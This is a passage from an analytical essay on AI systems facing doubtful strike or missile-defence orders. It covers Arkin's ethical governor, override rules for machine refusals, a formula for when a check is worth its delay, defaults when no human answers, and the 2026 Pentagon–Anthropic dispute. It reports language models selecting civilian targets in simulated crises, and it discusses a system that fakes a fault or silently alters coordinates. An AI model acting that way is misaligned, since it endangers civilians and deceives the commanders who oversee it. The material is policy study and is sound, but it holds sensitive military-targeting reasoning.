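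The disguise also gives the ship's crew more time to decide. If the slower missile flew at 100 metres instead of 5, the ship's radar could detect it at nearly 58 km, and the crew would have about 160 seconds instead of 54. They would have even longer if the missile slowed down. An enemy who wants to keep the crew short of time has to fly the missile low and fast, which makes it easy to recognise.

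Some of the danger remains. If a missile is hidden close behind an airliner, the ship could have to either shoot near the airliner or wait too long. An enemy can also defeat the table by pushing the estimate below 50%. Forces can keep their thresholds secret and change them, and a captain who expects such tricks can lower them. But an enemy can also exploit a hasty defence, by sending cheap drones to use up its interceptors or by flying a raid among friendly jets in the hope that the defenders shoot at their own side.

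### Where to switch it on

Preset limits cannot include a legal consultation or weigh civilians whose presence nobody foresaw. If an interceptor is about to hit a missile over a ferry that is off its usual route, somebody would have to notice the ferry, estimate the harm from falling debris and compare it with the harm from letting the missile pass. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality or collateral damage estimation into military AI, and argue that doing so may not be technically possible. A fixed rule, such as no automatic fire towards a town, can approximate the comparison, but only for towns mapped in advance.

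These judgements must be made when someone chooses the mode and the limits, and there are usually hours to do so. Summers writes that in British targeting, a legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser asks whether it should. Both can examine a plan to use automatic fire beside an air route. They might accept automatic fire in the open ocean, require human consent within 50 km of an airport, and prohibit automatic fire in the sector from which friendly jets will return.

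The choice also needs an end time, because conditions change. A captain who turns on automatic fire at 22:00 for an expected attack may forget at 23:00 that the jets are due. If the weapon goes back to requiring consent at 22:30 unless somebody renews automatic fire, forgetting is less dangerous for the pilots, but more dangerous for the ship if the attack comes late.

For a base near a city, the most effective limit may be on when airliners can fly. If Iran had closed Tehran's airspace on the night of the shootdown in January 2020, flight 752 would have been on the ground, even if the crew with the misaligned radar had still had only ten seconds to decide.

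## How should an AI system given a doubtful order use the time it has?

An AI system that doubts a strike order should use the time left before the decision must be made to run the check most likely to change that decision, and should tell a person exactly what it doubts. If nobody answers, it should hold fire when the order is to attack. When it is defending against a missile, it may have to fire, but only within limits that people approved beforehand.

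The system's options also depend on its job. Suppose the order is to strike a building recorded as a barracks, and the newest picture shows a playground. Planning software can keep the building off the target list until an analyst has looked at it. Software that passes orders to crews should deliver the order with a warning about the playground and send the same warning to headquarters. If it silently stopped the order, headquarters would believe that a strike was under way. Software in the weapon itself is the last thing that can stop the strike, so it needs a rule for what to do if nobody replies to its warning.

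None of these systems should fake a fault or quietly change the coordinates. That might save the playground once, but commanders wouldn't learn about it and would soon stop trusting the system's real warnings.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" with two colleagues and US Army funding. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is software between a robot's controller and its weapon, and every lethal action that the controller proposes has to pass four tests:

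1. The robot must be certain enough of what the target is. People set the minimum before the mission.
2. The shot must not break any prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement, such as a ban on firing near a cultural landmark.
3. Some rule must require force in this situation. Otherwise the robot doesn't fire, even if nothing forbids it.
4. The harm to bystanders must not be too great for the value of the target. The software starts with the most effective weapon, looks for the least harmful firing position, and tries weaker weapons if the harm is still too great.

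If a shot would break a rule, the governor blocks it and reports the rule to the operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to do the job. If the robot isn't certain enough about a target, it can try to identify it better. The design therefore already includes graded responses. It also lets operators override individual rules, but changing a stored rule from the law of war requires special "two-key" permission.

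Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. They made the large assumption that sensors would eventually recognise targets accurately and report how uncertain they were. A governor that received the old database entry for the school at Minab, marked as 99% certain, could have allowed the strike. The main procedure has no step for working out how long a target will stay or how long to wait for the operator. When a test fails, the robot doesn't fire, whether it is attacking or defending.

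### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses a command, and that people should be able to override some refusals. Their examples are household robots and driverless taxis. The person overriding a refusal would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, the two sides would also have to go through a structured dialogue.

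The proposal would need changes to suit a strike. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal based on illegality, but not one based on danger to the surroundings, including other people. Allowing the first kind of override may do little harm when a taxi passenger accepts the fine for an illegal U-turn, but a commander who accepts liability for bombing a school does not make the attack lawful. Every bomb endangers its surroundings, so the ban on overriding refusals based on danger would prevent almost all overrides.

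A force could set different rules for overriding an AI system's refusal, depending on the kind of doubt. One commander could overrule a doubt about facts, for example by explaining that the "playground" is an obstacle course for recruits. If the target matches an entry on the no-strike list, the override could require a second person, as in Arkin's design. If the target is plainly a school full of children, nobody should be able to override the refusal.

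People also need to be able to question the AI system. Assaad and Dorsey say that safeguards must preserve people's authority to do so, especially when time is short, and that software whose reasoning nobody can examine is ill-suited to military decisions. A commander with three minutes can check a warning such as "Picture from Tuesday shows a playground", but not one that gives only "doubtful, 62%".

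*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) compares AI systems with human subordinates, who are often expected to question illegal orders. Designers can build a similar response into an AI system, but they can also remove it, and users can often bypass it.

Language models can already recognise many orders that are openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help with violations of the law of war, such as attacks on civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. The paper calls this ability fragile because it may fail in long exchanges or when the model acts with little supervision. The requests were also much easier to recognise as unlawful than a mistaken order like the one at Minab, which would have named a military compound, not a school.

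*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found worse behaviour when models chose targets themselves. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These models are now old, and none had special training for military work, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a model that refuses a blunt request may still make a bad choice twenty steps into a crisis. A system should therefore be able to add a check when it has doubts, but it should never be able to remove a check that people have made compulsory, however confident it is.

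### When waiting pays

Six quantities determine whether a check is worth the delay:

- *p* is the chance that the target is right.
- *V* is the value of hitting a right target.
- *L* is the harm of hitting a wrong one, in the same units as *V*.
- *d* is the share of wrong targets that the check catches.
- *f* is the share of right targets that the check wrongly stops.
- *e* is the chance that a right target escapes during the wait.

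Striking at once is worth *pV* − (1−*p*)*L* on average. After a wait, the force hits a right target only if it has not escaped and the check has not wrongly stopped the strike. It hits a wrong target only if the check misses the mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

*p*(1−*e*)(1−*f*)*V* − (1−*p*)(1−*d*)*L*

Subtracting the value of striking at once shows that waiting is better when

(1−*p*)*dL* > *pV*(*e* + (1−*e*)*f*)

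The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is what the force loses when correct targets escape or the check wrongly stops a strike.

Suppose *p* is 0.9, *L* is five times *V*, *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.05. The left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 5*V*, or 0.3*V*. The right side is 0.045*V* + 0.855*eV*. The two are equal when *e* is about 0.30, so waiting is better if the chance of escape is below that.

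If the force faced 100 such targets, each with a 10% chance of escape, it would hit 90 right targets and ten wrong ones by striking at once. It would hit about 77 right targets and four wrong ones if it waited. Waiting would spare six wrong targets but give up 13 right ones, so it is the better choice if hitting a wrong target does five times as much harm as hitting a right one does good.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs. Each row of this table changes one number and keeps the others.

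| Change | Waiting pays until *e* reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| *p* is 0.95 | 0.11 |
| *p* is 0.99 | Never pays |
| *d* is 0.9, perhaps because a drone gets a clear view from another side | 0.47 |
| *d* is 0.2, perhaps because a colleague watches the same video | 0.06 |
| *L* equals *V* | 0.02 |

A system with time for only one check should therefore usually prefer independent evidence to a second opinion on the same evidence, even if it takes longer to get. Further checks are worth less. In the original example, *p* rises from 0.90 to about 0.96 if the target passes the first check. A second, equally good and independent check then justifies accepting only about a 10% chance that the target escapes, and a third only about 1%.

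How quickly *e* rises depends on the target. For an ammunition depot, *e* may stay near zero all week. If a launcher stays in place for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment, *e* reaches 0.30 after about seven minutes. For a lorry approaching a tunnel at a steady speed, *e* stays near zero until the latest decision time and then jumps to one. A check that ends before that time adds almost no risk of escape, but overrunning by even a minute loses the target.

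### What the sum leaves out

Above all, the sum leaves out the law, which may forbid the strike whatever the sum's result. Suppose a commander values killing a general so highly that *L* is only a tenth of *V*. With *p* at 0.9, waiting never comes out ahead. Article 57 still requires the check if it is feasible, and it forbids the attack if the commander expects excessive civilian harm. The system should first rule out the unlawful options and use the sum only to choose among the rest.

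The sum also compares only two options, and not striking at all may be better than both. If *p* is 0.8 and *L* is still five times *V*, a strike without a check does more harm than good on average. Waiting for the check is then better than not striking only if *e* is below about 0.47.

The inputs are mostly guesses. An overconfident system that sets *p* at 0.99 when it should be 0.9 will skip a check that was worth making. Choosing *L* and *V* means measuring dead civilians and a destroyed launcher on the same scale. People have to make that choice before the mission and sign it, because otherwise it ends up hidden in the software.

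The formula is slightly biased towards striking early because it assumes that wrong targets stay where they are. But a family in a wrongly identified car may also drive away during the wait. If wrong targets leave as often as right ones, waiting is the better choice until *e* reaches about 0.39, instead of 0.30.

### Days, minutes and seconds

| Time left | What the system should do | If nobody answers |
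|---|---|---|
| Days | Block the target, state the reason, and request new evidence from a named analyst | The target stays off the list |
| Minutes | Keep tracking, run the automatic checks, and send one specific question to whoever holds engagement authority | Hold fire and keep tracking |
| Seconds, in an attack | Hold fire, or turn the weapon away if it is already in flight | Hold fire |
| Seconds, in defence | Compare another sensor if one has the object in view | Fire only within limits that people approved for this case |

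Slavkovik and colleagues point out that a machine that examined every command would be inefficient. They suggest fixed lists of commands to question, thresholds that prompt a closer look, or triggers that the machine learns from experience. For strikes, thresholds seem best because a force can write down and test a rule such as "question any building whose record is over a year old". Learned triggers might catch more mistakes, but they could change without anyone noticing.

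### When nobody answers

Suppose the system asks for confirmation at 14:12, the latest decision time is 14:15, and no reply comes. Someone must have decided beforehand what the system should do in that case.

If no further check is possible in an attack, holding fire is the better default, even when firing would be better on average. Firing is better on average when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L*+*V*), which is about 83% if *L* is five times *V*, so a *p* of 0.9 would be high enough. But the lawfulness of the strike may depend on the unanswered question. Silence may also mean that the radio link has failed, in which case nobody could call off the strike if a bus appeared.

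The default also affects whether people answer. A commander who wants the strike can get it by ignoring the question if silence means "proceed", but has a reason to read the question and reply if silence means "hold".

If the system held fire and nobody ever answered, the force in the example would lose 90 right targets to avoid hitting ten wrong ones. An enemy could stop strikes by jamming the link, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that military systems may have to act without communications. A commander can reduce these losses by deciding in advance which doubts should stop a strike if nobody answers. The order can say that silence means "proceed" if the only doubt is whether a launcher is loaded, but not if the supposed launcher might be a school bus. The system must never choose the default itself, because it could then treat a missing answer as permission.

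In defence, the better default depends on what else may be flying nearby. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people on a base, and a wrong shot would bring down a friendly jet with a crew of two. Counting only lives, firing is better if the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 2/22, or about 9%. If the wrong shot would instead hit an airliner carrying 150 people, the chance must exceed 150/170, or about 88%. A default to fire is therefore reasonable in airspace closed to airliners but very dangerous under an air route. Even where firing is the default, the system should look once more before it fires, in case the object has turned away.

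When the system asks the commander about a doubtful order, it should state the deadline and what will happen if no one answers, such as "No strike after 14:15 unless you approve". If nobody acknowledges the question within 30 seconds, the system should send it to a deputy. A "yes" that arrives at 14:17 should not start a strike by itself, because the commander approved what was on the screen at 14:14. The crew can keep tracking the target and ask again at the next opportunity.

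### Could a company's limits hold up missile defence?

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly about whether a confirmation might come too late. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

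Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

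The Pentagon's accounts differ on the type of missile and the date of the conversation. Albergotti describes hypersonic missiles and a conversation in early December 2025. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites Michael's statement to the court, which dates the meeting to 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception.

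In a podcast in March, however, Michael said that Anthropic had offered an exception for the missile and then another for a drone swarm. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he rejected these exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. His account supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence, but it doesn't settle whether someone at the company first suggested a telephone call, since the talks went on for months. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

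The contract could not have physically stopped an interceptor. Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its classified systems, the company can't see how forces use the model, and can't alter it or switch it off. The district court treated this as undisputed. A model's training, however, can make it refuse a request without anyone at the company acting. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But an installed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new one before use, so a rehearsal of a missile attack could reveal a refusal in time to fix it.

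If Michael's account of the meeting is correct, the arrangement would have been unworkable, because his own scenario allowed 90 seconds and a call to explain the attack to a company could easily take longer. An exception in the contract would have taken no time. One broad exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones would cover both of his examples, though he was right that nobody can list every emergency. Most of the remaining disagreements would be about launching attacks, where there is usually more time to talk.

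The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its contracts, and the courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. The district court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court ruled against the company in a related case on 25 September.

### False urgency

If marking an order "urgent" removes checks, commanders will be tempted to do it. They may overstate urgency in good faith, as at Kunduz, where the ground commander apparently believed in an emergency that didn't exist. False urgency makes *e* too large in the formula. If a commander puts the chance of escape at 50% when it is really 10%, the system will skip a check worth making, and over 100 targets the force will hit ten wrong ones instead of four.

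Before accepting that an order is urgent, the system should ask what will happen at the deadline and check the answer against what it can observe. If the answer is that a truck will reach the town at 14:20, the system can easily compare that with the truck's speed. A building cannot escape, so an urgent order to strike one needs a different reason for the deadline.

The commander may know something that the system can't see, such as an intercepted message that a launcher will fire in five minutes. The system should then accept the deadline, record who gave it and why, and drop only the checks that no longer fit. Staff can later compare the recorded deadlines with what happened. If 80 of 100 "urgent" targets were still in place an hour after their deadlines, the headquarters has a problem with how it declares urgency. A review can't undo a mistaken strike, but it makes the next false deadline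 harder to declare. The record could also matter to an investigator, because some self-made deadlines carry less weight in law.

### Questions that people wave through

A system that asks too often trains people to press "confirm" almost every time. If they catch only a tenth of the wrong targets, *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.1. They also wrongly stop almost no strikes, so *f* can be taken as zero. Waiting is then worthwhile only while *e* is below about 0.06, and many of the questions no longer justify the delay.

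The system should ask a question only when the answer could change the decision, and should word it so that the person has to look at the picture. "Which side of the building is the gate on?" is better than "Confirm target?", because a person can easily say yes to the latter without looking. Questions that require looking take longer to answer, which is another reason to ask few of them.

### Delay and soldiers' lives

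While a system waits for an answer, a mortar may be killing the soldiers who asked for the strike. The formula can include this harm by adding *pC* to the right side, where *C* is the expected harm to the force during the wait if the target is real. In the original example, if *C* is a fifth of *V*, waiting is worthwhile only when *e* is below about 0.09. If *C* is more than about 28% of *V*, waiting is never worthwhile.

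The objection is sometimes correct, and a system that ignored it would be badly designed. But even under fire, the soldiers may be able to move behind a wall or use smoke while somebody spends a minute on the check.

### Misjudging the time left

The system may also be wrong about the latest decision time. If it thinks it has 15 minutes but has only 12, a 14-minute check will lose the target. It should estimate a range of times, plan to finish by the earliest, and update the range as the target moves. It should also show the operator the assumptions behind the estimate, such as "the truck stays on this road".

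A system that mistakes an airliner for a missile will also underestimate how much time it has, as a human crew would. It can reduce this risk by calculating a deadline for each possibility, such as 20 seconds for a missile and four minutes for an airliner. In defence, it must still work to the shorter deadline while a missile remains a serious possibility. But displaying both deadlines would remind the crew that the urgency depends on an unconfirmed identification, and that the first few seconds should be spent testing it.
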